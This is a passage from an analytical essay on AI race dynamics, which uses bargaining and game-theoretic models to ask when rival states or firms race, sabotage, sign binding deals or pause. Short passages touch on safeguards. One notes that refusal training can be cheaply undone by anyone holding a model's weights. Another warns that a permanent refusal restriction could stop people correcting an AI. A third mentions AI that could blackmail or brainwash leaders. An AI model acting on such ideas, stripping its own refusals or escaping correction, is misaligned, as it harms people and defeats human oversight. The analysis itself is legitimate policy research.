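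Some of these payments would change the odds of a later race. If A's help raised B's chance of winning from 40 to 50 percent, racing would be worth 40 to B instead of 32, and B could ask for more. Powell treats concessions that strengthen an adversary as a separate cause of war, citing the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis as an example. Medicines and money are safer payments in this respect than chips or research methods.

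States may care less about profits than about what the winner would do to them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it were able to. The United States could make public pledges, put assets in escrow that it would forfeit if it broke its word, or build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. The aim is to dissuade rivals from attacking before the United States gets such AI, but a believable guarantee would also make losing a race less bad. In the example with a prize of 100, B would let A build alone if B valued the guarantee and its share of the economic benefits at more than 32 combined.

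Patell and Guest think that rivals can reassure each other more easily when they are uncertain, so complete information can make this part of a bargain harder. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that nobody can resist or constrain its holder. A state that doubts AI could ever give its rival such an advantage needs less convincing that the rival wouldn't abuse it. If everyone knows that the United States will get one, the United States will find it much harder to make a credible promise not to abuse it.

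### Whether supremacy can be divided

A common objection is that this reasoning does not apply to the main prize, supremacy in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that only one party can have supremacy and that the others get nothing of value.

Fearon doubts that AI would give a state such complete power over a nuclear-armed rival. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he argues that a state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, even for an attacker with AGI and drone swarms, and can resist coercion over its vital interests. Other analysts worry that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon replies that a threatened state would have many countermeasures, including smuggling weapons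 into cities in advance. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that lost an AI race would keep much of what it values most, and the two sides would bargain over the rest. Companies and states without nuclear weapons would not have this protection.

Even if supremacy cannot be divided, it may be possible to compensate the party that goes without it. Fearon points out that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Parties can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among their families without a fight.

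Such arrangements can be unworkable in practice. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, and Fearon doubts that anyone proposed letting the two candidates alternate. But he attributes this to conventions and domestic politics, not to the nature of a throne. A more basic problem with taking turns at AI supremacy is that whoever went first could use its power to refuse to step down.

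Powell argues that an indivisible prize does not explain a fight. War over such a prize is like a lottery that destroys part of it, so both sides would do better with a lottery that has the same odds and destroys nothing. If A and B draw lots for supremacy and A has a 60 percent chance of winning, the draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Both prefer this to the 48 and 32 they expect from racing. The same argument applies to leaders who like to gamble, since the draw gives them the same chance of winning everything.

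The difficulty is that if B loses the draw, it gets nothing by honouring the result but would get 32 on average by racing. Powell compares this to arbitration, which can spare both parties the expense of a court case only if the loser cannot reject the result and sue anyway. He concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because there are agreements that both sides prefer, but the sides may be unable to commit to them.

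### More than two parties

With more developers, the race still destroys value that they could share. Suppose six developers have equal chances of winning, the prize is 100, and the risk is 20 percent whether one races or all do. Racing is worth about 13.3 to each, while an equal split would give each about 16.7.

But if five of them stopped unconditionally, the sixth could build alone and expect 80. Each will therefore want its promise to depend on everyone else's. Bova and colleagues address this by making the windfall clause take effect only once all competitors have signed. This protects those who sign early, but also gives every company a veto. A company that held out until last could demand up to 33.3, which is the 13.3 it expects from racing plus the entire 20 the deal would save. If two companties demanded that much, the other four would be left with less than the 13.3 each expects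 from racing.

Small errors also add up as the number of parties grows. Suppose each party overestimates its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Two parties can agree on a split if they put the risk above 17 percent, but six must put it above 37.5 percent.

Adding rivals can make an agreement harder to reach, but it may also make the agreement more valuable. In Bova and colleagues' main example, which has two companies, a company that doesn't yet know who is ahead would pledge the whole prize if it thought a donated prize was worth at least 58 percent as much as winning it. With five companies, the threshold falls to about 33 percent under their formula, because the race would be much more dangerous without the clause.

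Payments could also attract new developers. If each company that might win gets a share for holding back, outsiders have a reason to become contenders. A lasting agreement would need some way to limit entry, perhaps by controlling access to advanced chips.

### What is left to explain

In the model, two parties who agree on the odds and the risk have little reason to race. As long as an agreement would prevent more loss than it caused, some division or lottery would be better for both than racing. Powell therefore reduces Fearon's three explanations to two, private information and commitment problems.

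Powell also thinks that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve, yet some of these wars continue. Before the Second World War, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted. It became more willing to fight as it became more confident that it could not satisfy him. If AI developers likewise raced harder as they learned more about each other, private information would be a poor explanation of their race.

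Powell credits Fearon with a possible exception, in which even fully informed parties can end up in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt. Powell considers this a weak explanation unless a theory also shows why they would settle on the worse outcome. His objection is strong when the parties can talk, since all would gain by moving together to mutual restraint, but weaker when there are many parties and some hold out for better terms.

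If rivals have complete information, a prize they can divide and a chance to negotiate, they can fail to agree only because they cannot commit to keeping an agreement. In the main example, A and B would both sign a split of 58 to 42 if it were binding. If they race anyway, at least one of them must expect the other to break the deal later.

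## Promises that the winner of the race could break

A *commitment problem* arises when one side cannot bind itself to keep a deal that it will later gain by breaking. This differs from distrust, in which a party is unsure what its rival wants and might be reassured by learning more. Learning more doesn't help with a commitment problem, because the other side already knows that its rival will have both the power and a reason to break the deal.

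Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes how the inability to make a binding promise can lead to war when one state is growing stronger. That state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its rival later, and both states would prefer that guarantee to war. But both know that it will be worthless once the growing state is dominant, so the rival may attack while it still can. This can happen even if the promise is sincere, because the leaders who make it will face different temptations later, and other people may be in charge by then.

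### How far and how fast power can shift

Powell derives a condition under which such deals fail. In the model, two sides, A and B, share benefits that arrive over time. Either can fight at any point to secure its expected share of the remaining benefits, though, as before, fighting destroys some of them. If A is about to become stronger, it has to keep B from fighting with what it can hand over today and what it can credibly promise for later. A cannot credibly promise to accept less than it will then be able to take by force.

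Suppose the benefits are worth 100 now and 900 later. If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything, which is worth 500, but it loses 100 in the fight, leaving 400. If B waits, A will get far more capable AI, and B would then have only a 5 percent chance of winning a fight. A can give B the whole 100 today. Later, though, A could expect to win 95 percent of the 900 by fighting, with almost no losses, so it will leave B no more than 45. Waiting is therefore worth at most 145 to B, so B fights now, even though both sides have full information.

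Fighting leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. If it costs A 100 as well, each side gets 400 from the fight, although there was 1,000 to share. B would have settled for 100 now and slightly more than 300 later, leaving A with almost 600. The deal fails because A would have no reason to hand over 300 later, when B could win only 45 by fighting.

In general, Powell shows that bargaining breaks down if

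V_A(later) − V_A(now) > S − [V_A(now) + V_B(now)],

where V is what a side can secure by fighting and S is everything at stake, all in present values. The left side measures how much A's power grows from one period to the next. The right side is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, A's power grows by 855 − 400 = 455, while peace saves only 1,000 − 800 = 200.

A smaller shift would make a deal possible. If B could still win a third of later fights, waiting could be worth as much to it as fighting now. A slower shift would also help. For example, the 1,000 might arrive in ten instalments of 100, with B's chance of winning falling by five points each time, from 50 to 5 percent. If B takes the whole first instalment and waits, it can still fight over the remaining 900 with a 45 percent chance of winning, which is worth 305 after the cost of 100. Waiting is then worth at least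 405, slightly more than the 400 from fighting at once. Waiting is also better at every later stage.

If power shifts once and for good, and both sides care enough about the future, the condition becomes

Δ > d / (1 − d),

where Δ is the fall in B's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 20 percent, B's chance has to fall by more than 25 percentage points before B attacks. If fighting destroys half or more, no fall is large enough.

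The same threshold applies to concessions that strengthen a rival, such as selling it advanced chips. Building on a model of Fearon's, Powell finds that a series of small concessions need not cause a war, even if each one leads to further demands. War becomes a danger when a single concession raises the rival's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d). On this reasoning, gradual chip sales are less dangerous than handing over a finished system that would let the buyer overtake the seller at once.

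### Promises made before a decisive advantage

Superintelligence might shift power further and faster than anything in Powell's historical cases. If it gave one state a decisive advantage, nobody could hold that state to its earlier promises. States normally keep many of their promises because they will need partners again, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need any.

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to making such promises credible. First, the temptation to break them may be large, because a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a state whose economy AI has transformed. Second, the state's aims may change, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the current leaders. No government has had a decisive advantage, so a government's record under ordinary constraints is weak evidence of how it would behave without them.

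Companies in the same country can make binding promises more easily than states can, because a court can enforce a contract between them as long as the winner is weaker than its own government. They could bind themselves to share profits, for instance, even if Washington and Beijing could not. These promises all concern what the winner does with its AI. A promise to stop developing AI is different, because a party can break it before anyone has won.

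Commitment problems within a country can also prevent a deal between countries. In the earlier bargaining example, racing was worth 48 to A, and a deal could give it up to 68. Suppose A's ruling party gets 80 percent of A's payoff if it stays in power and 20 percent if it doesn't. A deal that gives the party an even chance of staying in power is worth at most 34 to the party. If winning the race would raise that chance to 90 percent, racing is worth about 35.5, so the party races. In Powell's model of this problem, the opposition is willing to compensate the ruling party for making peace, but it cannot commit to paying once it takes power.

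### Racing

If B doesn't believe A's promise, its first option is to keep racing. In the same example, both sides preferred a 58–42 split to a race, which was worth 32 to B. If A builds the AI under this deal and gains a decisive advantage, B receives its 42 only if A chooses to honor the deal, and otherwise gets nothing. B should therefore keep racing unless it is at least 76 percent sure that A will honor it.

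This explanation works less well when the race could kill everyone. If a catastrophe is worth −900 to each side, a race with a 20 percent risk is worth −148 to B. If A would develop AI safely on its own, B would do better to let A win, even if B got nothing. B would race only if it expected A to dominate it and considered domination almost a third as bad as the catastrophe. At a 5 percent risk, B would race even if domination were only about 2 percent as bad. Broken promises can therefore explain why a state races if it fears subjugation or thinks the risk is low, but they don't explain well why a company would race if it would only lose money by losing and believes that the risk is high.

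### Sabotage

B could also try to stop A from getting the advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to deter such bids, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack, and call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*.

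The example with 1,000 at stake shows why sabotage could be tempting. Suppose an attempt costs B 20. If it works, the sides stay equal, and B can expect half of the benefits both now and later. If it fails, B gets half of today's benefits and 45 later. Sabotage is better for B than waiting if its chance of success is above about 17 percent, and better than open war if that chance is above about 80 percent. These figures leave out retaliation, which could make sabotage much less attractive.

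In a chapter of the Perry World House volume, the political scientist Karl Mueller discusses how states might deter such attacks, and several of his points are also reasons not to rely on sabotage to keep the peace. Outsiders will probably struggle to tell how close a project is to AGI, so a saboteur could strike too late, or strike a project that was no threat. China might prefer to let the United States get there first and steal the results, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

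Sabotage is hard to deter. An attacker can act covertly, which makes retaliation harder, and some attacks are so cheap that even a small chance of success could justify them. Defenders have to protect laboratories, chip factories, power supplies, software and staff, and Mueller notes that protecting only some of these may achieve little because the attacker can choose another target. If both sides keep disabling each other's projects, neither gets a decisive advantage, but each has a reason to hide its work and strike first.

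Miles Brundage's chapter in the Perry World House volume suggests a narrower role for force, in which a coalition of states would threaten it, in extreme cases, against states that violated agreed safety standards. States would then know in advance what would provoke an attack, so they could comply more easily than with a threat against any project that becomes too successful. But the proposal requires the kind of agreement between states whose absence makes sabotage attractive.

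### Preventive war

The most extreme response is a war to stop A before it becomes too strong. This follows from the worked example if B expects to lose almost every later contest.

However, Powell's threshold suggests that such a war would be rare between nuclear powers, because in his model a war that destroyed half or more of what both sides valued would be worse than any loss of power. To choose war, B would have to consider domination comparable to nuclear devastation, or think that the war would stay limited. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, also point out that economic shifts large and rapid enough to provoke preventive war are "exceedingly rare". But that evidence is about ordinary growth, and people who expect superintelligence to transform an economy within a few years expect it to be an exception.

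Bombing A's data centres might only delay the shift in power, because A could rebuild them in better-protected places. The attack would also give A a stronger reason to defeat B. A war that delays the shift by a year is worth much less to B than the 400 in the example, which assumed that the winner would keep everything for good.

Powell shows that a state may also fight when power is not shifting, because deterring its rival forever would be more expensive than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union could "drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He thought the United States might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment. The United States never started that war, even though it could see the Soviet nuclear arsenal growing. An AI race with no end in sight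 could create the same temptation, since each side would have to keep up with the other indefinitely.

### Signals of restraint

Patell and Guest model when American assurances of restraint could prevent such attacks. A is either restrained or aggressive, and a restrained A gains nothing by dominating B. Only A knows which type it is. A moves first and chooses how costly a signal to send. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If B doesn't, A gets a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it against B.

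Suppose that war gives each side a payoff of −20, domination gives an aggressive A 100 and B −200, and both get 0 if A leaves B alone. B then attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10 percent.

A promise doesn't change B's estimate if A gives up nothing by making it, because both kinds of A would make it. Fearon gives an example from July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to give it whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

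The model compares four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When A pays | Example | Does it reassure B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk cost** | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
| **Instalment cost** | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| **Tied hands** | Later, but only if it dominates B | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if the penalty is at least 100 |
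| **Reducible cost** | Now, but it recovers the money by leaving B alone | Assets in escrow | Yes, if the deposit is at least 100 |

Sunk costs don't show B that A is restrained, because an aggressive A would accept a larger cost than a restrained one. A restrained A would accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would accept up to 120, because avoiding the war also lets it gain 100 from domination. In Fearon's account of threats, a costly signal is informative when a less determined state would not want to send it. Sunk costs don't work that way here, because the aggressive A that B fears has the most to gain by looking harmless.

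Penalties and deposits can work without revealing whether A is aggressive. If an aggressive A would lose more than it gained by dominating B, it would leave B alone, and B would have no reason to attack. Patell and Guest find that these measures can signal A's type only if an aggressive A would rather fight a war at once than leave its advantage unused. In this example, the penalty would then have to be at least 120.

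A's aims could also change. With these numbers, B attacks if a restrained A has more than a 10 percent chance of turning aggressive. This threshold applies only if B is relying on A's character. A penalty of more than 100 would still deter an A that had turned aggressive, unless it also came to value domination more highly.

A large enough penalty is hard to find in practice. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes, but existing proposals may not cover AI weapons. One unsuccessful 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons might involve no members of the armed forces and end within a week. Patell and Guest also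 suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, which would help only while those officials stayed in office.

Partial reassurance may be enough if B is uncertain about more than A's aims. Suppose B sees a 50 percent chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that A would be the one to get it, and a 30 percent chance that A would then use it against B. The combined chance of domination is 7.5 percent, below the 10 percent at which B attacks. The model makes restraint less likely than this example does, because it assumes that A will certainly get the advantage unless B attacks. It also assumes that an attack always succeeds and that domination is worse for B than war. If an attack could fail or lead to nuclear war, B would need less reassurance.

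### Would AI give anyone a decisive advantage?

All three responses assume that AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Fearon doubts this in his chapter of the Perry World House volume, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*. He argues that to do so, AGI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks neither is likely.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could realistically test, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could make the problem harder by using decoys and by choosing its moves with private coin tosses, whose outcomes no AI would have the information to predict.

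Missile defence faces similar problems, since missiles can change course unpredictably and states have other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon mentions Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that seems to be partly a response to American missile defences. He also reports a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, states could move their missile submarines to large lakes.

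AI-driven growth would not solve the problem either. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and skill decide the outcome, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can therefore prevail in a nuclear crisis if it cares more about what is at stake.

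If he is right, the 5 percent in the worked example is far too low for a nuclear-armed laggard. B would be willing to wait if it could count on keeping a third of the later benefits. Nuclear weapons wouldn't get B a third of the profits from AI, but B may value keeping its territory and government more than that.

The argument is strongest against the idea that AI would soon let one great power conquer another. It is weaker in a few other respects:

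- **Time.** Building decoys and dispersing weapons takes years, and a sudden advance could come before a state had finished. Fearon accepts that the arms build-up needed to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous.
- **Other kinds of attack.** He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he considers the most extreme versions of AI persuasion fanciful.
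- **Perception.** Mueller points out that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than what it can really do. A government might attack to prevent an advantage that its rival could never have obtained.

Neither side can test a first strike, so an attacker cannot be sure it would work and a defender cannot be sure its weapons would survive. Fearon thinks the attacker's doubt would usually prevent an attack, but it is less clear whether that doubt would also reassure the defender.

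### Guarantees that might hold

If a decisive advantage is possible, a remedy has to either let B enforce the deal or leave A much worse off if it breaks the deal. Shared control would let B enforce it. If both states had to approve every important use of a jointly owned AI, neither would gain power over the other, so neither would have to rely on a promise. The arrangement would fail if one partner could seize the system, copy it or secretly build another.

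Patell and Guest propose a related arrangement that relies on a third party. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids a problem with deposits of money, which a state might wait to get back before it attacked. The arrangement's effectiveness would still depend on how many chips the United States kept at home and whether it could recapture the others before the host reacted. The host would also have to be willing to act against the most powerful state in the world.

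An automatic penalty would take effect even if the host was afraid to impose it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. For AI, Patell and Guest imagine a mechanism that would cut the power to a state's military data centres if it launched a first strike. But a false alarm could disarm an innocent state, and a rival would have a reason to cause one.

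The most ambitious remedy is to build AI that refuses to help dominate other countries. A developer could write respect for sovereignty into its *model specification*, the document that describes how it wants its AI to behave. If the AI always followed the specification, A could not use that AI to break its promise. But current training methods don't make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse.

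B would also have to verify that the AI systems it knows about would refuse and that A has no others. Ruling out others may require tracking most of A's computing power. Even a reliable refusal to fight might not be enough, because an AI that helps with ordinary science could contribute to inventions that A turns into weapons. The AI would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same restriction. Patell and Guest warn that such a permanent restriction could prevent people from correcting an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong. A guarantee against domination could therefore increase q, the risk of losing control.

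A less demanding approach is to keep power from shifting so suddenly. In the example with ten instalments, B was willing to wait because it received benefits while it could still fight for the rest. AI developers could likewise share benefits and access throughout development instead of promising to share them at the end. Access to the AI would preserve more of B's power than medicines or money would, but it would also help B race.

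## Whether fully informed rivals race or stop

Rivals who cannot make binding promises can still watch each other, and if one sees the other stop, it may stop too. Economists have recently modelled races in which both sides know the risk and immediately see each other's moves, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One model implies that no catastrophe is bad enough to delay the race, while two others imply that a high enough risk leads the rivals to stop or slow down.

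### Why the size of a catastrophe can cancel out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, presents the most pessimistic model. *Preemption* means acting early only because waiting would let a rival act first. In the model, two rivals can each deploy an AGI at a cost of I. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises as safety research continues. A safe AGI is worth V, of which a share S goes to the rival and the rest to the side that deployed it. If the AGI is unsafe, each side loses D.

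The leader, which deploys first, gets on average

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower gets

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both formulas, because a catastrophe ruins both sides no matter who caused it. It cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. As long as the follower's share is below one half, leading is better if

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π],

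and D has no place in this condition.

Suppose π is 80 percent, I is 10, D is 900 and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. Leading is then better than following if V is above 12.5. If V is 100, the leader gets 80 − 180 − 10 = −110 and the follower gets −180, so each side would rather lead. If D were 9,000, the leader would get −1,730 and the follower −1,800, so leading would still be better by 70.

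A developer with no rival would compare the −110 from deploying with the 0 it gets if nobody deploys, and would wait. It would deploy only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π],

which is 237.5 in the example. Tan calls this the survival threshold. The *suicide region* is the range of values between the two thresholds, here 12.5 to 237.5, in which competition drives developers to deploy an AGI that neither would deploy alone. A worse catastrophe raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one where it is, so the region grows. With D at 9,000 it extends to about 2,260. The companies modelled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues behave similarly when there are too many of them.

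A policy article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in the suicide region today. It argues that both understand the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace and gets 0, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and the other numbers stay the same, a state would strike only if V were above 237.5. This is the same as the survival threshold for AGI when the winner takes everything. The only difference is that peace continues if a state holds back from a nuclear strike, whereas the rival deploys if a side holds back from AGI. Tan explicitly assumes this because he is modelling a race that is already under way, in which a rival's acceleration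 is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

The cancellation also requires that holding back gain no time for safety research. Using the same π in both formulas assumes that the rival deploys at once. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy a year later, and that the extra research would raise the chance of a safe AGI from 80 to 86 percent. Following would then be worth −126 instead of −180, and leading would be better only if V were above 80. D would now affect the decision, because holding back would reduce the chance of losing it.

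D also matters if the two sides differ in how careful they are. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with 80 percent probability and its rival's with only 70 percent. Following is worth −270 to it, so it would rather lead even if AGI had no economic value. Tan calls the extra incentive (0.1 × 900 = 90) the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so among developers who each think they are safer than their rival, those who think a catastrophe would be worst have the strongest reason to hurry.

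Waiting may also let a developer learn from its rival's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also delay to learn from a rival's trial without risking their own product. A developer has this reason to wait when the likely failure is a faulty product or a scandal, but not when the failure would destroy the developer that waited too.

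Because more fear does not help in his model, Tan looks for remedies that treat the leader and the follower differently. One is a penalty for unsafe deployment that only the deployer pays. The authorities would have to collect it beforehand, since nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe. To make the leader as cautious as a planner who counted both sides' losses, the penalty would have to be 2D, twice the loss from global ruin, or 1,800 in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much, but argues that a smaller penalty would still help. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower's share would have to be about 49 percent. At 50 percent, leading has no advantage, and the cancellation no longer matters.

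He also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how dangerous AI is, would not slow the race unless it led to such penalties or sharing. He cites the fact that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were raising the alarm. That is weak evidence for the cancellation, because leaders would also have sped up if they thought the risk was low or meant to stop later, when the danger was greater.

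### A race that ends when both firms stop

*Racing to Ruin* describes rivals of that last kind. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology. Until a firm stops, its technology advances at a constant speed, so its level equals the time the firm has spent in the race. They assume stopping is final because rebuilding the teams and infrastructure could be too expensive. A firm that has stopped still profits from the technology it has, but earns less if its rival continues.

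A disaster would end both firms' profits forever. Its *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. This rate depends only on the level of the more advanced firm. The hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears only when both firms have stopped development.

Suppose a firm is level with its rival and believes the rival is about to stop for good. If the firm continues a little longer, it raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It should continue as long as the percentage gain is larger than the risk. For example, if another month of development would raise its future profits by 3 percent, the firm should continue if the risk of disaster is 2 percent and stop if it is 4 percent.

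The race's ceiling is the level at which the risk equals the gain. In an earlier draft, Fudenberg and Koh described it as the stopping point of a firm that "persistently but mistakenly believes its rival is about to stop". Such a firm is as optimistic as possible about how further development would improve its position, so a firm with accurate beliefs has no better reason to continue. The race's floor is the stopping point of a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started.

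Fudenberg and Koh prove that every equilibrium ends between the floor and the ceiling if each firm immediately sees the other stop and it is common knowledge that both are rational. The proof for the ceiling uses *backward induction*, working out the last decision first.

1. Suppose that only one firm is still developing when it reaches the ceiling. Its rival has stopped for good, at the same level or a lower one. The gain from further development is then no larger than the hazard, so the firm stops.
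2. Suppose instead that both firms are still developing at the ceiling. If either stops, the other sees this, becomes the only active firm, and stops for the reason in step 1. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and the two will be level when it ends.
3. Continuing cannot be better than that. Even if the rival stood still, a firm at the ceiling would do better to stop than to go on alone. If the rival goes on too, it takes some of the firm's profits and may prolong the danger. So neither firm goes past the ceiling.

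Step 1 relies on the assumption that a firm gains no more, in percentage terms, from getting ahead of a weak rival than from getting ahead of a strong one. The floor follows from the same assumption, because the last firm to stop has a rival at least as advanced as the monopolist's, and so has at least as much reason to continue. The argument also works for more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop, and that each of them can in turn prompt the rest to stop, until only one is left.

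Beyond the ceiling, the firms cannot get stuck racing each other, as they could in a one-shot stag hunt, because each can work out how its rival would respond to seeing it stop. A firm would therefore be wrong to expect its rival to race regardless. That expectation could be right if firms learned of a stop only after a delay or doubted each other's rationality.

### How far the firms go before they stop

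Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the result with a contest for market share. A firm at level x whose rival is at level y earns profits in proportion to

e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The first factor is the size of the prize, which grows at rate β with the firm's own technology. The fraction is the firm's share, and γ measures how much a lead affects that share. At level x, the hazard is λ₀e^(κx), where λ₀ is the initial hazard and κ is its growth rate.

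When the firms are level, further development raises a firm's profits at the rate β + γ/2. A monopolist's profits rise at the rate β + γ/(e^(γx) + 1), which falls as x grows because the monopolist has less market share left to win. With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the ceiling is where 0.8 = 0.2e^(0.4x), so x = ln 4 / 0.4, or about 3.5. The floor is where 0.3 + 1/(e^x + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4x), so x is about 1.9.

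The chance of disaster before reaching these levels is high, even though the levels themselves look moderate. The table also shows a third stopping point, which both firms would choose if they could sign a binding agreement to stop together.

| Stopping point | Level | Hazard at that level | Chance of disaster before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding agreement** | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| **Floor (monopolist)** | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
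| **Ceiling** | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

With these numbers and a discount rate of 10 percent, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that in equilibrium both firms stop at the ceiling, after a race that had a 78 percent chance of ruining them.

The firms stop so much earlier under the binding agreement because firms that advance side by side take no market share from each other. Their profits grow at a rate of only 0.3, so both would like to stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. But if one firm stopped there, the other would go on, because its profits would then grow at a rate of 0.8. Between levels 1.0 and 3.5, the firms are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and seeing each other's moves does not help them stop. Past 3.5 they are in something like a stag hunt, where it does. Perfect monitoring therefore lets them stop at 3.5, but not at 1.0, where they would stop if they could commit to it.

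More danger does restrain these firms. If the initial hazard doubles to 0.4, the ceiling falls to 1.7 and the chance of disaster before that point drops from 78 to 63 percent. If the initial hazard is 0.8 or more, neither firm starts. More rivalry has the opposite effect. If γ rises from 1 to 2, so that a lead brings a larger share, the ceiling rises to 4.7. In such steep contests, one firm may stop before the other, but the second firm still stops short of the ceiling.

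The example depends on the hazard growing. If it stayed at 0.2 forever, there would be no ceiling, because further development would always raise profits at a rate above 0.2. Even a monopolist would never stop, and disaster would be certain to happen eventually. Developers would stop only if the danger from more advanced AI eventually outgrew the profit from it. People who worry about superintelligence usually expect this, but nobody has measured either rate.

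### A race that firms can slow down

Real developers can also slow down, or stop and start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's paper of September 2026, allows for both. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot change. There is a hazard only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and it may grow with the distance between them. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, stopping does not remove the danger at once, because existing AI remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

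A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, δ. As before, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and that is all the firms lose.

The main result compares two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing plan, firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance at speed g, so they never get ahead of it. If one firm is ahead under this plan, the laggard races to catch up while the leader typically slows down or waits. A plan is an equilibrium only if following it is each firm's best response in every situation, including those the plan would never lead to.

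The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would make racing forever, starting level with safety research, exactly as valuable as it actually is. If R is that value per unit of current profit and r is the discount rate, the effective hazard is

1/R − (r − α + δ).

If the hazard is the same at every distance above safety research, the effective hazard is simply that number. The outcome depends on where it lies relative to two cutoffs:

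- Below (1 − g)(α − δ), only racing is an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − g)(α − δ) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is.

Let g = 0.5, α = 2, δ = 1 and r = 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the discount rate of 3 represents 10 percent a year, the cutoffs represent risks of about 1.7 and 3.3 percent a year. The table shows what each plan is worth to a firm, per unit of its current profit, if both firms start level and follow that plan under a constant hazard.

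| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| **0.8** | 0.36 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| **1.2** | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

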